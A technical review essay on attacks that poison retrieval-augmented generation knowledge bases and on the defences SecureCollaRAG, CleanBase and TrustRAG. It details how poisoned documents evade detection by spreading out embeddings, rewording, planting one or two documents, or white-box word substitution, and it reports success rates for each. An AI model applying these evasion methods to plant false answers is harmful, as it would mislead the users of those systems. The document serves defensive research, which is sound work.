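The broader pattern is more convincing, because across the four datasets and three models, the Adaptive Tampering Attack had a higher success rate than PoisonedRAG in all 12 comparisons with FilterRAG and in 11 of the 12 with SecureCollaRAG. The exception was Qwen on the financial data, where PoisonedRAG succeeded 22.20% of the time and the new attack only 9.08%. On the same data, the new attack succeeded more often than PoisonedRAG with both DeepSeek-V3 (6.12% against 3.56%) and LLaMA3 (24.24% against 14.40%).

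Wang and colleagues do not explain the exception. SecureCollaRAG scores the documents before the answering model sees them, so changing that model should have little effect on which documents get through, unless the same model also runs the common-sense check. PoisonedRAG's success rate on the financial data still varies sixfold between models. Much of that variation probably comes from how each model uses the remaining documents, which makes the success rate a poor measure of how well an attack evades detection.

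Document length and wording explain the results for FilterRAG. Kumar and Sahaym found that PoisonedRAG's documents for Natural Questions had a median length of 36 words, including the copied question, compared with 81 for genuine documents. A short text that repeats the question and argues for one answer has a high density of related words. An altered genuine document keeps its original length and most of its wording, so its density barely changes. The tampering attack would therefore evade FilterRAG even if all its documents had nearly identical embeddings.

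### Which documents got through

Wang and colleagues also report SecureCollaRAG's true and false positive rates for classifying documents on MediNote with DeepSeek-V3, but they do not define a positive. It must mean a genuine document here, although in most work on detection it means a poisoned one. Their formal analysis assigns 1 to genuine documents and 0 to poisoned ones. They also interpret a low true negative rate as evidence that the Adaptive Tampering Attack is covert, which makes sense only if the negatives are poisoned documents.

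The paper's "false positive rate" is therefore the share of poisoned documents that the defence missed, and its "false negative rate" is the share of genuine documents that the defence removed. The table uses these descriptions. The static attack plants fixed, hand-written falsehoods.

| Attack | Poisoned documents missed, without common-sense check | Poisoned documents missed, with check | Genuine documents removed, without check | Genuine documents removed, with check |
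|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 13.50% | 5.67% | 11.60% | 5.00% |
| PoisonedRAG | 6.67% | 0.25% | 10.03% | 6.86% |
| Adaptive Tampering Attack | 19.55% | 6.38% | 11.01% | 2.98% |

Reading the figures the other way would reverse the conclusion. With the common-sense check, the defence would have caught 97% of the Adaptive Tampering Attack's documents, and the attack would become the easiest of the three to detect.

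Without the check, SecureCollaRAG missed about three times as many documents from the new attack as from PoisonedRAG. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the altered documents are harder to detect. Adding the check reduced the share missed from about 20% to 6%. The check judges what a document claims, so making the documents less similar to each other doesn't help an attacker evade it. The attacker would instead need plausible falsehoods.

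SecureCollaRAG's classification results do not match the attack success rates (ASR) very well. It missed only 0.25% of PoisonedRAG's documents, but the ASR was 5.24%. It missed 5.67% of the static attack's documents, but the ASR was 0.60%. Some of the wrong answers under PoisonedRAG were therefore probably ordinary mistakes or the result of removing useful genuine documents.

The source reputations also suggest that the new attack is better hidden. On MediNote, malicious sources ended with an average reputation of 0.018 under PoisonedRAG and 0.287 under the Adaptive Tampering Attack. On the financial data, the figures were 0.016 and 0.246. Honest sources still scored far higher under the new attack, at 0.818 and 0.793, so the defence could distinguish the two groups. Because a source's reputation follows the average credibility of its documents, the network must have scored the altered documents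 as more credible than PoisonedRAG's. But the network also uses length, keywords and tone, which an altered document largely inherits from the original, so the reputations do not show how much dispersion contributed.

### Whether the plots show dispersion

The evidence for dispersion comes from t-SNE plots, in which PoisonedRAG's documents form a separate cluster while those of the Adaptive Tampering Attack are spread among the genuine ones. Wang and colleagues give no cosine similarities or distances for either set. They also ran no detector that relies only on embeddings, so the claim that the attack evades such detectors is untested in their paper.

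The plots may not show text embeddings. Wang and colleagues call the plotted data "document embeddings" in the main text but "document feature vectors" in the appendix. If the second term refers to SecureCollaRAG's twelve features, the points' positions also reflect length, keywords and emotional tone.

Even a t-SNE plot of the embeddings could not establish how dispersed the documents are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clusters in a dataset cannot be inferred from its t-SNE plot. A t-SNE plot is unaffected by adding a constant to all the squared distances between points, so data with strong clusters and data with almost none can produce exactly the same plot.

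A t-SNE plot therefore can't show whether a detector with a similarity threshold would catch the poisoned documents. For embeddings of length 1, adding 1 to every squared distance lowers every cosine similarity by 0.5. Suppose that poisoned documents have a similarity of 0.93 to each other and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0.77. A second dataset where these similarities are 0.43 and 0.27 would have the same t-SNE plot. A detector that flags pairs above 0.9 would catch every poisoned document in the first dataset and none in the second.

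t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist, which matters more for the claim that the new attack's documents blend in. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) present five datasets whose points form clear groups by similarity, but whose t-SNE plots do not show them. They tried a wide range of settings on the three smallest, and the groups still did not appear. These datasets contain sensor readings, cell measurements and particle collisions rather than text, and each has at least 58,000 points, so they show only that the problem can occur.

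Bergam and colleagues give an example closer to detecting poisoned documents. They plotted financial data on 5,050 users, 50 of whom had committed fraud. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the rest, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart. They also plotted embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, which fall into five topics. Adding 220 artificial points, chosen to disrupt the plot, halved a standard measure of how distinct the topics appeared. In both cases, points that looked mixed in the plots were easier to separate in the original data.

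The Adaptive Tampering Attack's documents may well be dispersed, but the plots cannot show whether they are. A better test would repeat Jiao and colleagues' comparison of documents for the same question, using the altered documents.

Unless the comparison is restricted to one question, altered documents about different patients would look dispersed simply because the patients differ. Wang and colleagues say the boundary in the PoisonedRAG plot appears among documents for the same question, but they do not say whether documents for the same question can also be compared in the plot for the new attack.

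The paper also does not report how many altered documents concern each question. Its procedure alters a genuine document and then generates a matching question, which suggests that there may often be only one altered document per question. If so, the attack would evade a detector that looks for groups because there would be no group to find, as with CorruptRAG and other attacks that plant a single document, and varying the falsehoods would not contribute to the evasion.

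### Training the defence on the attack

SecureCollaRAG was trained on documents from the same attack it was tested against, an advantage that a deployed defence might lack. Wang and colleagues used the Adaptive Tampering Attack to create the poisoned documents in their data, then used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The attack's low success rates against the defence are therefore less impressive, since a new attack would normally be unfamiliar. The attack also looks stronger, because its documents got through more often than PoisonedRAG's even though the network had trained on many like them.

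Kumar and Sahaym tested a similar kind of document against a detector that had not been trained on it. They changed only the target fact in genuine passages and matched the passages' length to that of other genuine documents. Their detector, which they had trained on poisoned documents in the style of PoisonedRAG, uses a document's length, its overlap with the question, its embedding and its relation to the other retrieved documents. On medical text, it caught every PoisonedRAG-style document but missed every edited passage. The retriever still fetched 96% of the edited passages. On Natural Questions, the detector missed 12% of PoisonedRAG's passages without the copied question and 95% of the edited passages.

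The results are not directly comparable with SecureCollaRAG's 6% because the detectors and datasets differ. They do suggest that altering genuine documents is an effective way to evade a detector trained on other attacks. As with FilterRAG, however, the edited passages differ from ordinary poisoned documents in length and wording as well as in their embeddings.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for SecureCollaRAG. It concerns the risk R, the combined probability that the defence accepts a poisoned document or rejects a genuine one. Their bound is

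R ≤ ε + (1 − ε)e^(−γ)

Here γ is a margin that describes how clearly the network separates poisoned documents from genuine ones, and ε is the probability that a document falls on the wrong side of this margin. If ε is 0.05, the risk is at most about 10% when γ is 3 and at most about 40% when γ is 1. The theorem also requires an acceptance threshold between e^(−γ) and 1 − e^(−γ), which exists only if γ is greater than about 0.69. At that value, the bound on the risk is above 50%.

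The guarantee therefore depends on a clear separation between poisoned and genuine documents. Wang and colleagues justify this assumption with the t-SNE plot for PoisonedRAG, which shows a boundary between the two groups. They then present the Adaptive Tampering Attack as a way to remove that boundary. If the plots are a good guide to separation, the theorem's main assumption fails for the attack they designed to test the defence.

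The contradiction is only partial, because the margin refers to the network's internal representation of the documents. Documents that look mixed together at the start may become separable once the network has processed them, and on MediNote the full defence caught about 94% of the altered documents. But Wang and colleagues do not report γ or ε for either attack. Their proof relies on training to push the two groups apart, and success on the training data does not guarantee the same margin for new documents, particularly those from an unfamiliar attack. The theorem therefore gives no numerical limit on the risk from the Adaptive Tampering Attack.

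In a second part of the theorem, Wang and colleagues claim that the risk eventually falls to e^(−γ) or less, as malicious sources lose their reputations and the remaining errors disappear. This does not follow from their proof, which shows only that a source's reputation approaches the average credibility of its documents. That average need not be close to zero. In their experiment on MediNote, malicious sources using the Adaptive Tampering Attack still had an average reputation of 0.287.

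## CleanBase and the search for near-identical groups in a whole knowledge base

In May 2026, Jin and colleagues published CleanBase, a detector that uses only embeddings. Wang and colleagues never tested their attack against a detector of this kind. CleanBase scans the whole knowledge base before anyone asks a question, so it does not slow down the answers. It finds small groups of documents that are unusually similar to each other and deletes every document in those groups. It needs only the documents and an encoder, so whoever supplies the knowledge base can run it without access to the retriever or the language model.

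### How CleanBase finds groups

CleanBase computes an embedding for every document and links two documents if either is among the other's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. This keeps the search manageable, because the Natural Questions knowledge base has about 3.6 trillion possible pairs of documents but at most about 27 million of these links.

Nearest neighbours are often similar for innocent reasons, so CleanBase then discards all but the strongest links. It takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their similarities, and keeps only links with a similarity above

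τ = μ + zσ

The default value of z is 2.5. If the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.08, the threshold is 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.80. When Jin and colleagues left this step out, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the genuine documents in Natural Questions.

Finally, CleanBase flags every clique of three or more documents, meaning a group in which each document is linked to all the others. If five poisoned documents have pairwise similarities between 0.85 and 0.95, all ten pairs pass the threshold of 0.80, and CleanBase flags all five documents. Now suppose there are only three documents, A, B and C, with similarities of 0.84 between A and B, 0.83 between B and C, and 0.78 between A and C. A and C fall below the threshold and are not linked, so the documents form a chain instead of a clique, and all three stay in the knowledge base.

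Every larger clique contains cliques of three, so CleanBase flags a document exactly when it belongs to at least one triangle, meaning three documents that are all linked to each other. To avoid all triangles among five documents, an attacker must push the similarity of at least four of the ten pairs below the threshold. A triangle can also mix poisoned and genuine documents, so two near-copies of a genuine document could cause CleanBase to delete the original along with them, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

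The threshold depends on the knowledge base as well as on the attack. Thousands of nearly identical form letters in a company's files will raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so CleanBase may miss a group of poisoned documents that it would catch in another knowledge base.

### What the error bounds depend on

Jin and colleagues derive an upper bound on each of CleanBase's error rates. Both bounds depend on p, the probability that the similarity between two documents exceeds the threshold when they are not poisoned documents for the same question. The bound on the false positive rate rises with p, the number of neighbours allowed per document, the size of the knowledge base and the number of poisoned documents in it.

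The bound on the false negative rate depends mainly on s, the share of pairs of poisoned documents for the same question that exceed the threshold. A triangle needs three links, so s enters as a cube. As long as unrelated documents rarely crowd the poisoned ones out of each other's lists of neighbours, the bound is close to

1 − s³

CleanBase should miss at most about 6% of the poisoned documents if 98% of the pairs exceed the threshold, and at most 49% if 80% do. This bound applies only when the attacker plants at least three documents per question. It overstates the miss rate when there are five, because each document then belongs to six possible triangles and CleanBase needs to find only one of them.

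The bound on false positives is of little use for a large knowledge base. One of its terms exceeds 1 unless the average document has fewer than about 4.5 unrelated documents whose similarity to it is above the threshold. For Natural Questions, that requires p to be below about 1.7 in a million. Jin and colleagues mention only that p is below 1% if similarities follow a normal distribution and z is 2.5. The exact value under those conditions is 0.6%, which would give the average document nearly 17,000 unrelated documents above the threshold. The true p is probably far lower, because CleanBase calculates its threshold from nearest neighbours, which are more similar than random pairs.

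The normal distribution is also a poor guide to how often very high similarities occur. Jin and colleagues tried setting the threshold six standard deviations above the mean similarity of random pairs. In Natural Questions, 2.34 billion of the 3.6 trillion pairs exceeded this threshold, too many to search for cliques, whereas a normal distribution would put only about 3,500 above it. Genuine documents about the same subjects probably account for most of these pairs.

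The derivation also treats the similarities between different pairs as independent, but two documents that closely resemble a third usually resemble each other. By Schubert's inequality, if both have a similarity of 0.95 to the third document, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.805, which is above the threshold in the example. Triangles of genuine documents are therefore more common than the calculation assumes, and the actual false positive rate could exceed the stated bound.

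### Results on six knowledge bases

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six knowledge bases. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER come from Wikipedia, FiQA covers finance, SciFact covers scientific claims, and ArguAna contains arguments on various subjects. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each answer matched the attacker's target answer. The table gives PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) before and after CleanBase removed the documents it had flagged, along with CleanBase's false positive rates for the black-box attack.

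| Knowledge base | Genuine documents flagged | Black-box documents missed | Black-box ASR | White-box documents missed | White-box ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.8% | 9.6% | 88% → 12% | 72.6% | 91% → 73% |
| HotpotQA | 4.0% | 1.0% | 97% → 6% | 23.8% | 94% → 28% |
| FEVER | 3.4% | 13.0% | 28% → 6% | 66.0% | 37% → 30% |
| FiQA | 0.8% | 4.4% | 45% → 13% | 38.2% | 52% → 25% |
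| ArguAna | 1.1% | 6.0% | 10% → 6% | 0.2% | 14% → 6% |
| SciFact | 0.1% | 0.0% | 48% → 7% | 4.4% | 62% → 15% |
| Average | 1.9% | 5.7% | 52.7% → 8.3% | 34.2% | 58.3% → 29.5% |

CleanBase stopped most of the black-box attack, leaving an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.3%. That figure overstates the attack's remaining effect, because the system sometimes gives the target answer without poisoned documents. In the simplest attack that Jin and colleagues tried, CleanBase removed every poisoned document, and the average ASR was still 6.3%.

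The 6.0% for ArguAna may be a misprint. After cleaning, the retriever fetched no poisoned documents from that knowledge base. A stricter version of CleanBase, which links two documents only if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, supposedly missed none. If the correct figure is zero, the average share missed is 4.7%.

Detectors that examine each document separately did much worse than CleanBase. PromptGuard and DataSentinel are language models trained to recognise instructions aimed at another model. PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of genuine documents on average and missed 35.6% of the black-box PoisonedRAG documents. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4% of genuine documents but missed 98.4% of the poisoned ones. These misses are unsurprising, since PoisonedRAG's documents contain false statements and no instructions. CleanBase was also faster. It scanned the 57,638 documents in FiQA in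 one minute, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took more than ten hours.

CleanBase detects other attacks more reliably when their documents share more text. It caught every document from the attack in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which begins each document with a fixed passage and adds a string optimised for retrieval. It missed 16.5% of the documents from Phantom, which activates when a chosen trigger appears in the user's question. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to Phantom's more varied documents.

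### The choice of encoder

The results above come from one encoder, Contriever-msmarco. Jin and colleagues repeated the test with other encoders on two knowledge bases, using the same black-box attack.

| Encoder used by CleanBase | Natural Questions, genuine flagged | Natural Questions, poisoned missed | FiQA, genuine flagged | FiQA, poisoned missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco | 1.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
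| Contriever | 2.6% | 41.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 0.6% | 92.6% | 0.3% | 25.8% |

With ANCE as the encoder, CleanBase missed nearly all the poisoned documents in Natural Questions, although the attacker had done nothing to evade it. Having a language model reword the documents had a smaller effect, raising the share missed there to 41.4%.

Jin and colleagues suggest that Contriever-msmarco captures meaning better. Another possible reason is that some encoders give high similarities to almost any two texts, as *GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports for the E5 model. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so with such encoders poisoned documents can score only slightly higher than genuine ones. If the mean similarity between neighbours were 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.03, the threshold would be 0.95 + 2.5 × 0.03 = 1.025, and no pair could pass it. ANCE's threshold must have been below 1, because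 CleanBase still flagged some genuine documents, but few pairs would pass a threshold close to 1. Neither paper tests this explanation on CleanBase.

CleanBase's detection rate also depends on the similarity measure. When it used the dot product instead of cosine similarity, it missed 91.4% of the poisoned documents in Natural Questions and 86.2% of those in FiQA. The dot product increases with the length of the embeddings, so a few documents with long embeddings can have high scores with many others.

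A defender can adjust the settings other than the encoder to trade one kind of error for the other. On FiQA, allowing more neighbours per document reduced the share of poisoned documents missed but flagged more genuine ones, while raising z had the opposite effects. Choosing a good encoder is harder because the defender has to know how it will embed the attacker's documents. Planting test documents would help, but the best encoder for one attack may not be the best for another.

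### What a 1.8% false positive rate means

On Natural Questions, CleanBase caught about 450 of the 500 poisoned documents but also flagged about 48,000 genuine ones, a false positive rate of only 1.8%. More than 99% of the documents it deleted were therefore genuine. Checking all the flagged documents by hand at one minute each would take about 800 hours.

The table repeats this calculation for each knowledge base, using the black-box results and 500 poisoned documents in each.

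| Knowledge base | Genuine documents in total | Genuine documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | about 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | about 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | about 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | about 460 | 478 | 51% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | about 95 | 470 | 83% |
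| SciFact | 5,183 | about 5 | 500 | 99% |

In SciFact, nearly one document in eleven was poisoned, so almost everything that CleanBase flagged was poison. In a real attack, 500 poisoned documents among several million would be much harder to isolate. An attacker who targeted only one question would plant five documents, and CleanBase would still delete tens of thousands of genuine documents from a knowledge base the size of Natural Questions.

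Jin and colleagues acknowledge that CleanBase can wrongly delete many documents, but they argue that genuine knowledge is redundant, so the system can usually find the same information elsewhere. In their main test of this claim, they asked up to 500 ordinary questions per knowledge base. On Natural Questions, the retriever fetched at least one relevant document for 52.2% of the questions both before and after cleaning. The average over all six knowledge bases fell only from 66.0% to 65.7%. Answer quality hardly changed, from 74.7 to 75.1.

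These results suggest that most users would not notice the deletions, but the measure of answer quality is weak. Jin and colleagues define accuracy as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's answer and a reference answer, so a wrong answer about the right subject can score well.

Ordinary questions might also never depend on the deleted documents, so Jin and colleagues had a language model write a question from each of 500 genuine documents, or fewer where there were not enough, that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. The average answer score fell slightly, from 83.4 to 82.8, after CleanBase cleaned the knowledge bases.

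This test contains few of the documents that CleanBase deleted. On Natural Questions, PromptGuard flagged about twenty times as many genuine documents as CleanBase did, so most of the sample probably came from PromptGuard's mistakes. The retriever found the source document for 94.4% of those questions before the cleaning and 92.6% afterwards, but with so few deleted documents in the sample, these figures are little evidence of whether the documents CleanBase deleted were redundant.

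The results for PromptGuard are more informative because it deleted most of the source documents. The share of these documents that the retriever found fell from 93.8% to 10.3%, but the average score fell only to 73.8. Either other documents often supplied the same information, or the score is not sensitive enough to reflect the loss.

CleanBase can also delete every genuine document on a topic. It flags a genuine document because at least two others closely resemble it, and then deletes the whole group. If a group of three articles is the only coverage of a minor event, the knowledge base loses all information about that event. Keeping one document from each group would avoid this, but it would also leave one poisoned document for each attacked question. In Zou and colleagues' earlier experiments, the attack succeeded about half the time with one poisoned document among five.

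*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a tool for finding documents that a retriever fetches for unusually many questions. Like CleanBase, the tool searches for near-duplicates, but it gives large groups of them less weight because they are often templated content. This should make it less likely to flag form letters and standard notices, although an attacker who planted a large enough group might also benefit.

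### Attacks that spread the documents out

Jin and colleagues tested two ways for an attacker to make PoisonedRAG's documents less similar. In the black-box version, the attacker knows how CleanBase works but not its settings, and has GPT-4o-mini reword the text as described earlier. In the white-box version, the attacker also knows the encoders and settings, and replaces words to bring each document closer to the question and farther from the other poisoned documents.

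The table gives averages over the six knowledge bases. The results for the original attacks with CleanBase come from the main experiments. The other success rates come from the adaptive tests, in which Llama 2 wrote the answers.

| Attack | Poisoned documents missed | ASR without defence | ASR with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, original | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Black-box, reworded | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
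| White-box, original | 34.2% | 48.8% | 29.5% |
| White-box, optimised for dispersion | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

The two sets of experiments do not match closely. Without a defence, the original white-box attack had an average attack success rate of 58.3% in the main experiments and 48.8% in the adaptive tests. The black-box averages agree, but individual results differ, such as 28% and 13% on FEVER. Differences of a few points are therefore not meaningful.

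Jin and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off: making poisoned documents less similar to each other makes them harder to detect but also less effective. The results for reworded documents only weakly support this. The average attack success rate without a defence fell by 5.9 points, mostly because of SciFact, where it dropped from 60% to 34%. On the other five knowledge bases, the average fell only from 51.2% to 49.4%. The reworded documents also filled almost as many of the retrieved slots as the originals did (94.6% compared with 95.9%).

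An attacker who expects CleanBase would gain from rewording the documents, which raises the attack success rate under the defence from 8.3% to 20.0%. The increase is larger on Natural Questions, from 12% to 52%. Jin and colleagues instead compare the original attack without any defence (52.7%) with the reworded attack under CleanBase (20.0%). That comparison measures the benefit of installing CleanBase, which is still substantial against this attacker.

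The reworded attack is probably weaker than it could be. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the paper's appendix suggests that the model reworded only the copied question. The attacker also never checked whether the new versions were further apart in embedding space.

Optimising the poisoned documents for dispersion let them evade CleanBase almost completely. It missed all of them in Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, and at least 87% in the other three datasets. The optimisation also weakened the attack, lowering its average ASR without a defence from 48.8% to 38.7%. On Natural Questions, the optimised documents filled 53% of the retrieved slots, compared with 97% for the originals, so much of this drop came from worse retrieval. CleanBase reduced the average ASR by only another 1.4 points.

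That trade-off may be specific to this set-up. The retriever and CleanBase used the same encoder, so the attacker had to keep the documents close to the question and far from each other in a single embedding space. If the encoders differed, an attacker who knew both might find it easier to keep the documents close to the question in the retriever's space and far from each other in CleanBase's. But if the defender kept CleanBase's encoder secret, the attacker would lack the information that made this optimisation possible.

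There is also little reason to think that poisoned documents need to resemble each other to work. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted five PoisonedRAG documents per question, then repeated each successful attack with one poisoned document at a time. At least one of the five was enough by itself in all 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA and in 91 of 92 on Natural Questions. The extra documents seem to help mainly by displacing genuine ones, which they can do without resembling each other. The poisoned documents for each question all supported the same target answer, so this evidence does not cover attacks that also vary the answer, such as the Adaptive Tampering Attack.

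### How far apart the documents can be

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured how far apart an attacker's documents can be in embedding space and still be retrieved. They studied checks that run when documents enter a knowledge base, using 100,000 genuine documents, the encoder BGE-large and a retriever that fetches ten documents. They represented the attacker's ten documents as points scattered around the embedding of the target question, and increased the scatter in steps.

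Their detector scored each document by its average similarity to the documents most like it in the same upload. They set the threshold to flag 1% of genuine documents in a single-topic upload. The similarities in the table follow from how they constructed the points. The points scatter in random directions, so the similarity between any two is about the square of their similarity to the question.

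| Similarity to the question | Similarity to each other | Close enough for retrieval | Evaded the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 or higher | 0.86 or higher | 100% | 0% |
| 0.88 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.82 | 0.67 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 67% | 100% |

Across a wide range of similarity, poisoned documents are too far apart for the detector to flag but close enough to the question for the retriever to return. A stricter threshold would narrow this range but would also flag more genuine documents that share a topic. Pathak and Sharma added a second check for documents that match the same sample questions. With both checks, the attacker's documents filled about 4.5 of the ten retrieved slots, down from all ten.

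An attacker needs actual texts whose embeddings lie near these points. Pathak and Sharma produced such texts by replacing words, but the results were so garbled that a perplexity filter caught all of them. They also wrote fluent documents, which filled all ten slots and made the system repeat a planted claim for 88% of the questions. Those documents passed a check that examines each one separately, but the paper does not report whether they passed the similarity check. It therefore leaves open whether a language model can write fluent documents whose embeddings are far enough apart.

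Pathak and Sharma also prove a limit on any detector that sees only the embeddings of newly added documents and a set of sample questions. The share of attacks it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of attack groups and genuine groups. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If attackers can make their groups match the distribution of genuine ones, no such detector can do better than chance.

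In tests, how well a classifier detected attacks depended on which genuine uploads it had to distinguish them from. Trained on thousands of examples, it separated the attacks perfectly from ordinary groups of documents on one topic. It did no better than chance against genuine groups that the researchers had moved, in embedding space, to the kind of location an attack would occupy. In a mixed stream that included such groups, it caught 4.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Real uploads on obscure subjects might look like these artificial groups, but the paper does not measure how common such uploads are. The tests did not include CleanBase, which compares documents across the whole knowledge base and so has information that the tested detectors lack.

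### One or two documents per question

An attacker can avoid CleanBase without any rewording by planting fewer documents. Two documents cannot form a triangle, so CleanBase can flag them only if they link to genuine documents. On FiQA, Jin and colleagues found that CleanBase did not reduce the attack success rate with one or two poisoned documents per question.

Without a defence, reducing the number of poisoned documents from five to two lowered the black-box attack's success rate on FiQA from 42% to 29%. With CleanBase in place, using two documents worked better than using five. The success rate with two stayed at 29%, compared with 19% for five reworded documents and 13% for the original five.

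Dahal and Xiong compared planting one document with planting five, using Llama 3 to write the answers. On Natural Questions, the target answer appeared in 64 of 100 replies with one document and 92 with five. On HotpotQA, it appeared in 60 with one and 96 with five. These counts include replies that mention the target answer only to reject it. When a language model judged whether the reply endorsed the answer, the single document succeeded on 42% of the Natural Questions targets and 35% of the HotpotQA targets.

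PoisonedRAG was designed to use several documents, so these figures probably exaggerate how much effectiveness an attack loses by using only one. CorruptRAG's single document describes the correct answer as outdated, which gives the model a reason to disregard the genuine documents. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that CorruptRAG succeeded on 85% to 97% of Natural Questions targets across four GPT models, while PoisonedRAG with one document succeeded on 52% to 75%. Competition from genuine documents was also limited, since for most questions in a sample of 50 without an attack, fewer than three of the five retrieved documents supported the correct answer.

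*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents another single-document attack. The planted document presents the correct answer as the established record, then describes a fictitious later correction. Before planting it, the attacker asks the system six questions to learn which sources it treats as reliable, and tests drafts on other models. With Llama 3.1 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 82% of the targets from Natural Questions, compared with 65% for CorruptRAG and 34% for PoisonedRAG with one document. On MS-MARCO, it succeeded on 40%, compared with 60% for CorruptRAG.

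Zhao and colleagues did not test CleanBase, which would normally miss a lone poisoned document. CleanBase can therefore force attackers to abandon groups of similar documents, but how much this weakens an attack depends on how persuasive a single document can be. It made PoisonedRAG considerably less effective on FiQA, while the newer attacks avoid much of that loss.

CleanBase's success against the Adaptive Tampering Attack would depend on which documents the attacker altered. Five altered copies of one clinical note would probably form a clique, even if each contained a different falsehood. One altered copy and its original would form only a pair, and altered notes about different patients would probably form no group.

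## TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GRADA at the moment of retrieval

TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GRADA, unlike CleanBase, run after the retriever has fetched documents for a question, and they compare only those documents. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for documents that are unusually similar to each other. GRADA instead keeps the documents that most resemble the rest, on the theory that a poisoned document resembles the question more than it resembles the genuine documents.

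### Comparing only the retrieved documents

Five retrieved documents form ten pairs and ten form 45, whereas the documents in the Natural Questions knowledge base form about 3.6 trillion. With so few documents to check, a defence can use slow methods, such as having a language model read every one. But the system must repeat this work for every question, including the vast majority that nobody has attacked. With TrustRAG's clustering, answering takes up to 1.4 times as long, and with the full defence it takes slightly more than twice as long.

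If CleanBase deletes a genuine document by mistake, that document is unavailable for every later question, whereas a defence that runs at retrieval leaves the knowledge base unchanged and withholds the document from only one answer. But the model receives only a handful of documents, so filtering out one or two can easily remove the only one that contains the answer.

The genuine documents are also harder to tell from the poisoned ones, because the retriever has chosen them all for the same question, as in the comparison by Jiao and colleagues.

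### How TrustRAG works

TrustRAG first sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the embeddings, assigns each document to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. TrustRAG treats a cluster as suspicious if its embeddings are close together, and the published threshold for cosine similarity is 0.85.

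K-means always produces two clusters here, even if every document is genuine. TrustRAG therefore compares the wording within each cluster using ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.25, and keeps clusters whose documents share little wording. In the first version of *TrustRAG*, from January 2025, clustering alone kept 53% of the genuine documents on Natural Questions without an attack, and adding the wording check raised this to 85%. Even with the check, clustering removed 18% of the genuine documents on HotpotQA and 29% on MS-MARCO.

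This stage relies on poisoned documents being alike in both meaning and wording. An attacker could defeat it by spreading out the embeddings, but thorough rewording might be enough. If five documents make the same claim in very different words, their embeddings may stay close while their ROUGE-L scores fall below the threshold. The ROUGE-L check, which is meant to keep genuine documents from being removed, would then keep the poisoned ones as well.

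The remaining documents go to a conflict-resolution stage, which uses the language model three times:

1. The model writes down what it already knows about the question.
2. It compares this text with the retrieved documents, groups the information that agrees, and discards what seems false or irrelevant.
3. It answers from either its own knowledge or the retrieved information, whichever it judges more reliable.

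A model that has learned that Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI can reject a planted document that names Tim Cook. Conflict resolution relies on the false claim contradicting the model's learned knowledge or another document, and does not directly depend on the number of poisoned documents or their embeddings. An attacker should therefore gain little from varying the wording, but more from choosing a subject the model has learned little about.

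### Which stage stops the attack

The 2026 version of *TrustRAG* reports results with and without conflict resolution. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 generating the answers.

| Poisoned documents among the five retrieved | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
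| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |

Clustering stops most of the attack when there are two or three similar poisoned documents. It is less effective with four, and the same happens on HotpotQA (12%) and MS-MARCO (18%). With only one genuine document left, k-means may split the poisoned documents between the two clusters, so some of them remain.

Conflict resolution provides nearly all of the protection against a single poisoned document. Clustering has no group to find, and its F1 score was only 3%. (F1 combines the share of poisoned documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, and 100% is perfect.) The drop in attack success rate (ASR) from 73% to 50% is therefore hard to credit to clustering. With GPT-4o, clustering alone lowered the ASR only from 39% to 35%, and adding conflict resolution lowered it to 4%.

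The evidence on dispersed documents is weaker. TrustRAG tested "diverse" PoisonedRAG documents, made by varying the instructions to the language model so that the documents differed in meaning, logic and style. With one to four poisoned documents among the five retrieved, the attack success rate was between 1% and 9%. TrustRAG reports this rate only for its two stages combined and does not report how far apart the embeddings were, so the test does not show whether clustering still worked.

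The documents may hardly have mattered in that test. The model, Mistral-Nemo, answered 64% to 68% of the questions correctly under attack and 70% without any documents. A defence that discarded every document would have been at least as accurate, and no poisoned document could have influenced its answers.

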